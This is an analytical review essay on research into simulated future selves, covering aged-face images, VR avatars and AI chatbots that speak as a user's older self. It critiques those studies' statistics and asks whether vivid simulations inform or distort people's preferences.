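The students in virtual reality made more progress on their weekly goals than the comparison group, and the effect was large (d = 0.88). The app had no such effect. Neither version improved progress on monthly goals, self-defeating behaviour, impulsiveness or grades. Even the weekly result is hard to interpret, because only one of the three questions used to measure progress was about whether students had achieved their goal. The others were about whether they had often thought about it and whether they had worked hard. The virtual reality group also met a researcher every week, who checked that their goals were specific and realistic. These meetings could have produced the effect without the avatar, and van Gelder and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

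### Vividness, similarity or connectedness?

The usual explanation for any effect is that seeing an aged face makes people feel closer to their older self, and so treat that self better. Researchers test this with mediation analysis. They check whether the picture changes a feeling such as closeness, whether that feeling is correlated with the behaviour, and whether the link between picture and behaviour weakens once they account for the feeling.

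In Hershfield and colleagues' neutral-face slider study, people who saw their aged face rated their similarity to their future self at 4.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw their present face. People with higher ratings saved more, and once the researchers took the ratings into account, the picture's direct effect on saving was no longer significant. But the researchers randomly assigned only the pictures, so the result does not establish that feeling more similar made people save more. Someone who takes the exercise seriously might both save more and report feeling more similar, without either causing the other. The study also did not measure vividness, so it could not show that similarity mattered more than vividness.

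Other studies suggest that vividness matters. *Looking Back From the Future* (Ganschow, Cornet and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which high-school students received a daily message from a social media account that showed an aged version of their own face. The students found it slightly easier to picture their future selves, and this accounted statistically for a drop in the delinquency they reported. Among the convicted men, those whose future self became more vivid reported a larger drop in self-defeating behaviour, while changes in similarity and connectedness did not predict the drop. However, that analysis fitted four predictors to data from 21 people, so its estimates are very unstable.

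Connectedness and similarity may also have different effects. A person can feel responsible for her older self, and look forward to becoming her, while hoping to be quite different by then. Ganschow and colleagues (2024) found that feeling connected but dissimilar to the future self narrowed the gap between what people intended to do and what they did. This makes sense for changing a habit, because a smoker who wants to quit needs to care about a future self who doesn't smoke. If he sees that person as just like himself, he might expect still to be smoking.

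The Dutch trial measured vividness, connectedness and positive feeling separately, and the app and virtual reality improved all three by similar amounts, between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations. Only the virtual reality group did better on weekly goals, so these feelings can't explain the difference between the two groups, though the meetings with a researcher might. Van Gelder and colleagues did not run a mediation analysis, but their results still count against the usual explanation that these feelings change behavior. Correlations can be misleading here too. The trial made students feel more connected to their future selves without improving their grades, even though McMichael and Kwan report that students who feel more related to their future selves get better grades, after accounting for self-control.

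The gains in vividness and connectedness also faded. Going by the reported effect sizes, between two-thirds and five-sixths of them had gone six months later, though the positive feeling held up better. The researchers suggest booster sessions, which an app could conveniently provide. These might maintain the feelings, but they would be worthwhile only if the feelings changed behaviour.

Seeing an aged face can also make people feel less close to their future self. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either an aged or a current photograph of themselves. The aged photographs produced more negative emotions towards the future self, which in turn reduced that closeness. Hershfield's team had found no increase in negative emotions in the windfall study, but their participants were about 20, while the Hong Kong workers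 were 41 on average. An aged face may be more uncomfortable to see for people who are nearer that age. The two studies also measured emotions differently, so age is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

It isn't clear that people need the picture. Ganschow and colleagues had students play the part of their successful future self, some in virtual reality and some in an ordinary room with an empty chair. The students in virtual reality reported feeling more similar and connected to their future self, imagining it more vividly and liking it more. Those in the ordinary room reported gains only in vividness and liking, but the differences between the two settings in similarity and connectedness were not significant. Hershfield's team accepted that writing a letter to one's future self might also work. They thought a computer picture might do more, partly because it is more definite than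 what people imagine and partly because people may trust a picture that comes from a forecasting program. That trust would be misplaced if people extended it from how their face will age to other parts of their future.

### What more saving shows about preferences

The savings experiments count a change in only one direction as a success. In the windfall task, only money put into the retirement fund counted. A student who put $800 into her checking account to cover next term's rent would also have been planning ahead, but she would have looked as short-sighted as someone who spent it on a party.

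Hershfield and colleagues wrote openly that they gave the slider faces emotions "to intentionally exert a demand or 'nudge'". In Mexico, the question under the selfies was how much clients wanted to save, with no mention that they might need the money now. There are decent reasons to want Mexican workers to save more. Robalino and colleagues report that compulsory contributions alone will give them less than 30% of their salary in retirement, but also note that even a small contribution is a considerable burden for many people on low incomes.

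The slider studies show the difficulty most clearly, because both groups saw the same figures for income before and after retirement. The aged face added no financial information, yet people who saw it chose to save more. We can't tell from the percentages whether the face helped them give proper weight to a figure they would otherwise have skimmed over or pulled them away from a choice they had good reasons for.

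To test whether the tool reveals what people want, researchers would need to allow for people saving less as well as more. Someone who saves so much that she never takes a holiday might see her older self and decide to save less. If the tool helped both her and someone who saved too little, average saving might not change, and researchers looking only for an increase would conclude that the tool had failed. Researchers could also ask people to choose again weeks later, without the picture, and to say whether they were glad of their earlier choice. If the change fades, as it did among the investment customers, there is some reason to doubt that it reflected a settled preference, though people also fail to keep resolutions they sincerely hold.

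Many advisers would recommend that most young workers save more, but no researcher could decide in advance whether medicine or engineering would be the better career for the woman choosing between them.

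## What happens when people talk with an AI version of their future self?

Users can ask an AI version of their older self about anything, so researchers have used these conversations to study more than saving. In trials by the MIT Media Lab and its partners, people usually felt closer to their future self after the conversation. In the one trial that asked about a real decision, more of them also changed their minds. But much of the added closeness seems to come from thinking about one's own future, which people can do without an AI.

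### Less anxious after one chat

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the 2024 *Future You*, a text chat with a simulated self aged 60, on 344 adults aged 18 to 30, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. One group of 73 filled in a questionnaire about their lives and hopes and then chatted with the simulated self for 10 to 30 minutes. Another 76 filled in the questionnaire but had no chat, 103 chatted with an ordinary virtual assistant, and 92 only answered the psychological scales twice.

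This study is better designed than most in the field because it includes a questionnaire group, to measure how much people gain from writing about their hopes, and a virtual assistant group, to measure how much they gain from talking with any chatbot.

On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 points among people who chatted with their simulated future self. It fell by 0.12 with the virtual assistant and 0.04 with the questionnaire alone, and rose by 0.21 among people who did none of these. The simulated self reduced anxiety significantly more than the questionnaire or no activity, but its advantage over the virtual assistant narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The gap between the two chats was smaller for negative emotions as a whole, which fell by 0.63 with the simulated self and 0.38 with the assistant. Feelings of being overwhelmed fell by the same amount after either chat. So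 some of the relief probably comes from chatting with a bot, regardless of its persona.

Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points after talking with the simulated self, 0.22 after the questionnaire alone, 0.06 after the virtual assistant and not at all with no activity. Writing about one's hopes in the questionnaire therefore produced about half the gain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the simulated self did significantly better than the questionnaire alone (p = 0.040). Rerunning their test on the published averages, spreads and group sizes gives a p-value closer to 0.1, although the same calculation closely reproduces several of their other results. They also report p = 0.040 for the questionnaire against no activity, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

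The simulated self clearly outperformed the questionnaire on one part of continuity, how similar people felt to their older self (a rise of 0.58 against 0.13). This is the least surprising part, because the program had built the older self from the user's own answers. It may also be the least useful for someone who wants to change, because Ganschow and colleagues found that people acted on their intentions more when they felt connected to their future self but dissimilar from it. The gains in vividness were closer, at 0.47 and 0.33. The study may have missed part of this effect, because the vividness questions were about the self in ten years, while the participants, who were 25 on average, had just talked with a self 35 years older.

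Optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection and concern for future consequences did not change significantly. Only people who used the virtual assistant gained significantly more agency, the belief that one can reach one's goals, than people who did no activity.

The two groups that filled in the long questionnaire ended up with 149 people in total, and the other two with 195. This could be chance, but less patient people could also have dropped out of the questionnaire groups, which would make the comparison less fair. Some of the published tests also imply a sample of 380 people instead of 344.

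### Text, voice or a moving face

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether a more lifelike older self would work better. They randomly divided 92 adults aged 18 to 40 into four groups of 23. Three groups interacted with a self thirty years older for at least about seven minutes: one exchanged text messages with it, one heard it speak in a copy of their own voice, and one talked with it as an animated avatar. The fourth group talked with a chatbot that had a standard synthetic voice and a neutral face.

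All three versions of the older self raised continuity more than the neutral chatbot did, by 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.60 for text. The differences between the three were not significant. People rated the text version the most realistic (5.71, against 5.41 for the avatar), perhaps because the avatar's speech lagged and its lips didn't always match the words. Albrecht and colleagues also cite evidence that people find an avatar with their own face more uncanny than one with a stranger's.

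The formats may still differ in how well they work, because a study with 23 people per group is likely to detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. The avatar produced 0.22 points more vividness than text. Based on the published standard errors, the avatar's true advantage could be as much as three-quarters of a point, or the avatar could be slightly worse than text. The cheaper text version still clearly had an effect, which is somewhat reassuring for developers on small budgets.

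Albrecht and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the older selves improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the neutral chatbot. Hope rose within all three groups, and motivation within two. But when they compared the groups and corrected for the number of tests, they found no significant effect on hope, motivation or mood, including anxiety, whose reduction was the main emotional benefit reported in 2024. The new trial does not confirm that earlier result, but it does not refute it either, because it was smaller and its comparison group also talked with a chatbot.

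People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more continuity (r = 0.39), with one measure accounting for about 15% of the variation in the other. Participants made both ratings soon after the conversation, so someone in a receptive mood may have given high scores on both. Albrecht and colleagues ask when persuasive conversation helps people explore who they are and when it manipulates them. The question is fair because an avatar that is good at making a user feel close to her future self as a doctor is probably also good at persuading her to become one.

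The paper's findings on realism are harder to interpret because they conflict. People who found the conversation more realistic became more relaxed according to the results section (r = 0.30), but less relaxed according to the discussion section (r = −0.31).

The format also seemed to affect what people talked about. In the text chats, about 53% of messages concerned careers and business. Reflections on life and the future made up 19% of messages in the text chats, 26% with the voice and 31% with the avatar. A few talkative participants could have produced much of this difference. If it holds up, though, the woman choosing between medicine and engineering might think mainly about jobs if she types and more about what makes life worthwhile if she sees a face, even with the same model and questionnaire answers.

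Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the language model matters more than the format, but they did not test this on people, because all their human participants talked with Claude 4. Their evidence is the simulated conversations that GPT-4 graded, in which Alibaba's Qwen 3 averaged less than a quarter of Claude 4's score. A gap that large might reflect a technical fault. Real users did gain more continuity in the 2025 trial than in the 2024 one, which used GPT-3.5. A better model could explain this, but so could other differences between the studies.

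Both trials lasted a single session. Albrecht and colleagues mention earlier work in which a voice chatbot at first had psychological benefits over a text one, but lost much of that advantage as people kept using it. Any benefit of hearing oneself at 60 could also fade as the novelty wears off.

### Who changed their mind?

Unlike these two trials, one by Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants to choose. Each of the 192 participants, Americans aged 18 to 28, named a real decision between two options, A and B. Of these decisions, 71 were about education, 50 about careers and 32 about moving somewhere else. Beforehand, 107 people leaned towards A, 77 towards B and 8 towards something else.

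The researchers then randomly assigned them to five groups. One group of 38 met a future self who had chosen A, 39 people met one who had chosen B, and 38 met both. Another 40 met both and a third self, who had taken an option the AI had come up with. The remaining 37 met no avatar. Afterwards, everyone said again what they would choose.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. For example, 7 people moved to A after meeting only the A self, and 3 moved to A in the comparison group, for a total of 10 out of 75. If the avatar made no difference, at least 7 of those 10 would be in the avatar group by chance about 17% of the time (one-sided p = 0.17; two-sided p = 0.31).

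The table compares the published p-values with ones recalculated from the counts.

| Change | With avatars | Without | Published p | Recalculated, one-sided | Recalculated, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A after meeting the A self | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| To B after meeting the B self | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| To A or B after meeting both | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
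| To B after meeting both | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.061 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| To the AI's option after meeting all three | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

Two results are reasonably well supported. People who met both selves changed their minds more often than the comparison group, and people who met a third self were more likely to choose something other than their original two options. The published p-values match only a one-sided test. The two-sided p-values are also below 0.05, but not below the 0.01 that a strict correction for running five tests would require.

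The evidence that a single avatar draws people towards its own option is much weaker. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these shifts significant in their abstract but marginal in their results, with p-values of 0.068 and 0.054. The first p-value does not follow from the counts. The second is hard to check because they give two different rates, 5.3% and 2.7%, for how many people in the comparison group moved to B. The lower rate fits their other figures, since four people in that group switched between A and B and three of them moved to A, which leaves one who moved to B. If two people moved to B instead, the one-sided p-value rises to about 0.15.

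The researchers may have calculated these p-values from different totals. They could reasonably have left out people who already leaned towards A, since those people couldn't move to A, but this would not explain the published figure if initial leanings were spread evenly across the groups. The comparison would then be about 7 of 17 with 3 of 16, and the one-sided p-value would still be about 0.15.

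The results from the group that met both selves are another reason to doubt that the avatars persuaded people to follow them. In that group, eight people moved to A and five to B. By comparison, seven people moved to A after meeting only the A self, and six moved to B after meeting only the B self. If the avatars were persuading people, an opposing avatar should have cancelled some of the effect, but the results show no sign of this. Though the numbers are small, they fit the simpler explanation that talking with any future self makes people reconsider. Developers may well be able to steer users with a single avatar, but this trial doesn't establish it.

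### Compared with what?

Even the stronger results depend on what the comparison group did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call its task "guided imagination" in the abstract, but they describe asking people to go through their usual thought process and click a button when they were ready to continue. That involves little guidance, and someone could finish in ten seconds, while the people with avatars talked for at least seven minutes. Some of the avatar group may have changed their minds simply because they thought about the decision for longer. A conversation with a neutral chatbot, like the one Albrecht and colleagues used, would have been a fairer comparison.

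The comparison is least fair for the AI's option, the path of the third self. Eight people chose it, which the researchers describe as more than seven times the rate in the comparison group. But nobody had suggested a third option to the comparison group, so its members had to think of one themselves. One of them did, and if one more had, the ratio would have been less than four. A one-sentence suggestion, such as "Have you considered becoming a bioengineering professor?", would probably persuade some people too, so researchers could test whether the avatar mattered by giving another group only the sentence.

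No avatar group improved significantly more than the comparison group in decisional conflict, agency or continuity. Continuity rose by 0.36 points among people who only thought about their decision, the same as among those who met the A self. In the 2024 trial, people who did nothing between the two questionnaires showed no gain. Participants in the later trial had just described a decision of their own, which may have been enough to make the future feel closer.

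Decisional conflict fell from 3.68 to 3.52 within the group that met only the B self. With five groups and several scales, one such result could easily arise by chance.

Oddly, the avatars changed people's choices, but the people who used them felt no clearer about those choices than the comparison group did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the avatars may influence what people decide more than how they feel about deciding. However, people who changed their choice reported weaker intentions to follow through afterwards (p = 0.001). They may have been right to reconsider and needed more time, but their new answers look too tentative to count as discovered preferences. The researchers did not check what anyone went on to do.

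They also report that people who found the avatar more persuasive, or who started with a stronger sense of agency, were more likely to change their minds. Both results are marginal (p = 0.074 and 0.062) and come from a model with 34 predictors and 192 people, so they may not hold in another sample.

Participants rated what they valued in the conversation, giving an average of 5.85 to its account of achievements and overall satisfaction, 5.70 to its sense of meaning, 5.33 to its visual realism and 5.01 to its emotional side. It is encouraging that they valued achievements and meaning more than visual realism, which fits the earlier finding that text works about as well as an avatar. Unfortunately, the achievements they valued most include details that the language model made up, such as the fifteen published papers.

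### Writing the letter oneself

In an older exercise that needs no software, Yuta Chishima and the social psychologist Anne Wilson had students write a letter to their future self and then answer it as that person. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, these students gained a stronger sense of continuity with their future self than students who only wrote the first letter. They also did more career planning and became more willing to put off pleasures for their studies. In another study, during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wrote to or from their future self felt better straight afterwards than people who wrote about their daily life.

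Jeon and colleagues compared this exercise with AI versions in a one-week study of 36 young adults. One group wrote the future self's replies themselves, another received letters from a simulated future self, and a third chatted with one. The AI letters were more engaging, but the benefits for career thinking and emotional support were similar in all three groups. About a dozen people per group is far too few to show that the methods work equally well. Still, the result is consistent with the other trials, where the conversation added less than one might expect to the benefits of reflecting alone.

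More engagement could matter outside a study, because many people will never write to their 54-year-old selves. But the engagement might not last. Albrecht and colleagues describe a mental health chatbot for young people that speaks as a future self, and half of its users found its answers sometimes formulaic at stressful moments.

The two exercises also produce different information. A student who writes her own reply has to decide what a good life as a doctor would contain, and she may notice that she has a lot to say about the salary but nothing about the patients. If the AI writes the reply, she learns whether she likes its answer. That is also useful, since reacting to an answer can be easier than writing one, but she is less likely to discover that she had no answer of her own.

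### Cues for imagining the future

Researchers who study episodic future thinking give AI a smaller role. They want people to imagine specific events they are looking forward to, because this seems to reduce delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it.

A common formula for delay discounting is V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the reward's value falls. Suppose someone has a k of 0.02 per day. To her, $100 in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 2), or about $33 today, so she would rather have $50 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $50 is worth about $6 to her and the $100 nearly $10, so she prefers to wait for the $100. Once the year has passed, she will change her mind and take the $50. She would not switch under the standard discounting formula, which uses a constant rate.

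If imagining future events lowered her k to 0.005, the $100 would be worth about $67 today and she would wait for it. (These numbers are only an illustration.) *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking* (Ahmadi, Rockwell and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory studies in which brief sessions reduced delay discounting among adults with obesity, and others in which people bought or ate less high-calorie food. Newall and Peacey suggest that such results occur because people start to consider more of the future when they choose, but they call the research on these interventions "nascent".

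The imagined events need not have anything to do with the choice. *AI Chatbot for Generating Episodic Future Thinking (EFT) Cue Texts for Health* (Ahmadi and Fox, 2023) gives examples from a participant in an earlier study, who imagined picking up a daughter from college and going fishing with friends who bet on who would catch the biggest fish. These short descriptions, which researchers call cues, contain no information about whether $100 later is a better deal than $50 now, so if they make the person more patient, it must be for another reason. Thinking about one part of the future may bring the rest of it to mind, as Newall and Peacey would predict, but a pleasant mood or a guess about what the researchers want might also contribute.

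Participants usually describe future events with an interviewer's help or in a survey they fill in alone. Interviews are expensive, and surveys tend to produce short or irrelevant descriptions. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore built EFTeacher, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It asks for events at several points between one month and ten years ahead. Each must be realistic, last no more than a day and be something the user looks forward to. The chatbot asks where the event takes place, who is there, what they are doing and how the user feels. It then combines the answers into three or four sentences in the present tense, which the user can revise until she is satisfied.

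In EFTeacher, the user supplies the event and the people in it, and the model helps with the wording. This seems better for finding out what people want than the division of work in the MIT tools. EFTeacher could still bias users because it rewrites their words, whereas human interviewers write down participants' exact words to avoid influencing them. But the user can compare a description of her own planned fishing trip with what she had in mind, which she can't do with a stranger's memories of thirty years in medicine.

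Researchers don't yet know whether cues written with AI reduce delay discounting. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the chatbot EFTeacher on 25 adults with obesity, who rated how easy it was to use and how vivid, exciting and important they found the cues. They had emailed 346 people who had volunteered for research before, and these 25 finished the study. A useful next trial would randomly assign people to a human interviewer or the chatbot and then measure their delay discounting. Ahmadi and Fox expect the chatbot to help people who have less education or find writing difficult, so the trial should include many of them.

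### Could a pleasant future make people do less?

Anne Wilson, who helped develop the letter exchange, objects that a chatbot may encourage unrealistic fantasies. This is a serious worry for tools that always describe success, even if users enjoy the conversation and feel closer to their future selves.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long studied why pleasant fantasies can backfire. She distinguishes expecting to succeed, which usually goes with trying harder, from daydreaming about having succeeded. In a study published in 1991, she and Thomas Wadden followed women on a weight-loss programme for a year. Women who expected to lose weight lost more, but those with more positive daydreams about it lost less.

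This was only a correlation, and women who were already struggling might have daydreamed more. In experiments published in 2011, Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen therefore asked some participants to fantasise about an ideal future. These participants had lower systolic blood pressure than the comparison groups, which the researchers took as a sign that they were less ready to make an effort. Students who had fantasised about a wonderful week also got less done that week. The explanation is that imagining success gives people some of the satisfaction of achieving it, so they relax.

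Poonsiriwong and colleagues want "awareness over acceptance", meaning that users should treat the older selves as prompts for reflection and not as authorities. The simulated self in the 2024 version also mentions that things may turn out differently. These are sensible precautions against believing a made-up future, but they don't address Oettingen's findings, because her participants were affected by their daydreams even though they knew they were daydreaming.

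Some positive thinking about the future seems to help. The cues used in episodic future thinking are pleasant, and people appear to become more patient after imagining them. But these cues describe events that the person realistically expects, such as a daughter coming home from college, so they are closer to what Oettingen calls expectations than to what she calls fantasies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that imagining the future works better when it involves a goal than when it is merely pleasant. An older self who describes being a tenured professor and drinking coffee on the porch is probably closer to a fantasy, especially for someone who hasn't yet applied to graduate school.

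The trials provide only indirect evidence about who is right. People in the 2024 study felt less unmotivated after talking with their simulated future self, the opposite of what Oettingen's work would suggest. However, they did not become more confident of reaching their goals or more concerned about future consequences, and feeling motivated does not mean that someone will act, for example by filling in an application.

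Researchers could test the objection by having two groups talk with the same older self. For one group, it would describe only how well a career in medicine turned out. For the other, it would also describe the main obstacle, such as failing an exam in the second year, and ask the user what she would do about it. Oettingen recommends a similar exercise, called mental contrasting, in which people imagine what they want and then what stands in the way. After a month, the researchers could count how many people in each group had contacted a medical school, or had looked into the obstacle and sensibly decided against applying.

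## How can a better-informed preference be told from one that vividness has produced?

If the woman leaning towards engineering decides on medicine after talking with her simulated older self, she may have learned something, or she may only be giving more weight to what has become easy to picture. If she learned something, reading the same information on a plain page should also have changed her mind. If vividness changed her mind, an equally vivid simulation of her as an engineer should draw her back towards engineering, and the conversation's effect should weaken as her memory of it fades. Both explanations could be partly true of the same person, so researchers need to estimate how much each contributed.

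### Was there a preference to recover?

Both accounts seem to assume that she had a preference beforehand, which the conversation either clarified or distorted. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with bets that give reason to doubt this. For example, one bet might offer a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $90, so that both are worth $9 on average. Many people choose to play the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people think more about the dollars they could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

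They concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. This isn't true of every preference, since someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years knows that she likes it. People are more likely to do this when the options are unfamiliar and hard to compare, as two careers are for a 24-year-old.

If the woman constructed her preference during the conversation, there may have been no earlier answer to recover. But some constructed answers are better than others. In 1993, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory compared the person who elicits preferences to an architect helping to build a defensible answer, rather than an archaeologist uncovering one. Her answer would be badly built if it ignored the length of the training, or if warmer lighting in the clinic would have reversed it. Researchers can check for both faults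 without assuming that she had a preference before they asked. They can't, however, judge a simulation by whether it returns people to their first answer.

### What vividness does by itself

In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages persuade better than dull ones, as advertisers have long assumed, and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this verdict in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* and pool 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. In each experiment, researchers randomly gave people either a vivid or a duller version of a message. The vivid version might use a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or one person's story instead of statistics.

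The vivid versions made attitudes more favourable by 0.31 standard deviations and strengthened intentions by 0.39. The attitude effect means that the average person who saw the vivid version was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the dull one.

Both figures are probably too high. Removing the outliers almost halves them, to 0.17 and 0.22, though Blondé and Girandola describe them as unchanged. The smaller experiments also clustered on one side of the average, as they would if researchers had left unsuccessful ones unpublished. Tests for this bias often miss it when there are so few experiments, and the results here were close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09). Blondé and Girandola consider the bias unlikely because neither result was significant.

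Vividness has sometimes made messages less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract one. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argue that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the information that comes to mind is. A film of a hospital might remind one user of her grandmother's recovery and another of her grandmother's death. If it drew the first towards medicine and pushed the second away, the average effect would be close to zero, even though the film had influenced both.

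A simulated older self gives a personal testimonial and usually speaks about something positive, and both features went with larger effects in the pooled experiments. The evidence on testimonials is thin, because only five of those experiments measured intentions, and both findings come from comparing different experiments with one another. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an avatar has as little effect as the average vivid message.

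Not every picture makes text more persuasive. An often-cited study found that an image of a brain made the text beside it more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined their results with the original data, and found that the image had little or no influence.

People are also poor judges of whether vividness has changed their minds. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than the dull ones did. So when users rate a simulated older self as convincing, researchers still need to check whether it changed their attitudes.

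Simulated futures prompt people to picture themselves in a situation, which a vivid message need not do. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) pooled 237 results from 40,705 people, some of whom were prompted to imagine a pleasant experience such as a holiday or a meal. The prompts moved a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 57th or 58th percentile. The effect was significant for intentions but not for behaviour, though fewer studies had measured behaviour.

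Moving and interactive pictures worked better than still ones. Online participants showed no significant effect, and Ceylan, Diehl and Wood suggest in their summary for marketers, *Marketers Want Consumers to Imagine Using a Product* (2023), that they may not have been engaged enough to imagine anything. A seven-minute conversation with one's own cloned voice is harder to ignore than an advertisement, so these averages may underestimate its effect.

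### Attention alone can change a choice

A user who spends seven minutes talking with a simulation of her future self as a doctor also spends seven minutes thinking about medicine. According to Mrkva, Ramos and Van Boven (2020), in *Attention Influences Emotion, Judgment, and Decision Making to Explain Mental Simulation*, this attention might account for much of what happens when people imagine the future.

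In the experiments, participants watched a stream of letters and pressed a key whenever they saw an X. Meanwhile, two pictures appeared for the same length of time, one near the letters and the other on the far side of the screen. Participants later rated the picture near the letters as more emotionally intense, although the researchers had assigned the positions at random.

In another experiment, people made 27 choices, such as $30 now or $85 in a week. For some participants, a cue drew attention to the later payment in three-quarters of the choices. These participants became more patient than those cued toward the immediate payment and those who saw no cues. They had not imagined their older selves or learned anything new about the money.

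Mrkva and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they suggest that attention largely explains how large the effects of imagining are. They compare the results of separate experiments and acknowledge that researchers still have to test attention and imagination against each other. But researchers should allow for this possibility when they design a comparison group. People who read a plain description of medicine should spend as long on it as others spend with the avatar, perhaps by answering a question after each paragraph.

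### Imagined events seem more likely

A vivid simulation can also change how likely people think an outcome is. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did, although the exercise contained no news about either candidate.

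In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also visited homeowners, telling some about the benefits of cable television, which was then new, and asking others to imagine enjoying those benefits. Weeks later, 19.5% of the first group and 47.4% of the second subscribed. This gap probably overstates what imagining usually does, because it is much larger than the average effect that Ceylan and colleagues found, and the percentages suggest that each group had only about 40 people.

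A common explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which introduced the idea, uses the letter K as one example. People tend to think that more English words begin with K than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but in ordinary text K is more often the third letter.

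The chapter *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment from the 1980s that tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Some participants imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy. Others imagined one with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, but struggling to imagine the vague ones made it seem less likely.

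This matters for simulated futures because software can make almost any outcome easy to picture, including very unlikely ones. It can therefore change a person's choice without changing what she wants. Suppose the woman rates a successful medical career at 9, an unsuccessful one at 3, and engineering, where the outcome is certain, at 6. If she thinks her chance of success in medicine is 40%, medicine is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 to her, and she should choose engineering. If a vivid simulation raises her estimate to 60%, medicine is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, and she should choose medicine. Her ratings are the same in both cases, but a survey that recorded only her choice would show that she had changed her mind.

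To tell whether a simulation has changed a student's preferences or only her expectations, researchers can ask her before and after it how much she would like each outcome and, separately, how likely she thinks it is. If only her estimate of the likelihood changes, they should compare it with real completion rates for people with similar grades, because the simulation might have corrected needless pessimism or made her overconfident.

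### What other people can report

More detail can improve a forecast if it is about the rest of life, as it was for the football fans who thought about their other activities before predicting how they would feel. In *Focalism* (2000), Timothy Wilson and colleagues found signs that these fans had realised how much those activities would take their minds off the game.

A simulation could use the same method by showing an ordinary Tuesday, with its commute, laundry and dinner, instead of the high points of a career. It might be just as vivid, but it would direct attention to what forecasters forget. The user could also list these activities herself before meeting the avatar, with almost no effort.

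A different solution is to ask someone who has had the experience. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Before some dates, a woman saw the man's photograph and personal profile, so that she could imagine meeting him. Before others, she learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors about half as large. Yet most of the women believed the photograph and profile were the better guide.

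In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel when a peer judged their personality. They predicted more accurately if they knew how one other person had felt after such a judgement than if they saw the judgement in advance.

A simulated older self sounds like such a report because it describes a life in the first person and past tense. But nobody lived that life, so the description lacks the experience that made the other woman's rating useful. Developers could build a more informative avatar by collecting reports from several hundred doctors, including people who left medicine, and having it present the range of their answers. Users might find this avatar less appealing, since the women in the dating experiment preferred the less accurate source.

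The participants in these experiments were similar to one another and the experiences were short, so one person's enjoyment was a reasonable guide to another's. Doctors differ more, and those whom medicine didn't suit are more likely to have left, so a working doctor's enjoyment is a weaker guide to the woman's. People also care about more than enjoyment. A doctor's happiness rating would not show whether the woman should value her patients' recovery more than her own free time.

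### Ways of testing a changed answer

The most direct way to test whether a simulation has improved someone's forecasts is to compare them with later experience. Researchers can't wait thirty years to see how a career turns out, but they could randomly give students choosing between medicine and engineering either a simulation or a plain description, ask them to predict how much they would enjoy a week following a doctor at work, and then have them spend that week. If the students who used the simulation predicted their enjoyment more accurately, they would have learned something from it about that week. Everyone would have to take part, including those who had chosen engineering, because people who choose medicine may enjoy the week more anyway. The test could not show that students would enjoy a whole career, and its results are harder to interpret when the experience changes the person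 who has it. It also can't assess preferences about things the students will never witness, such as what happens to patients after they go home.

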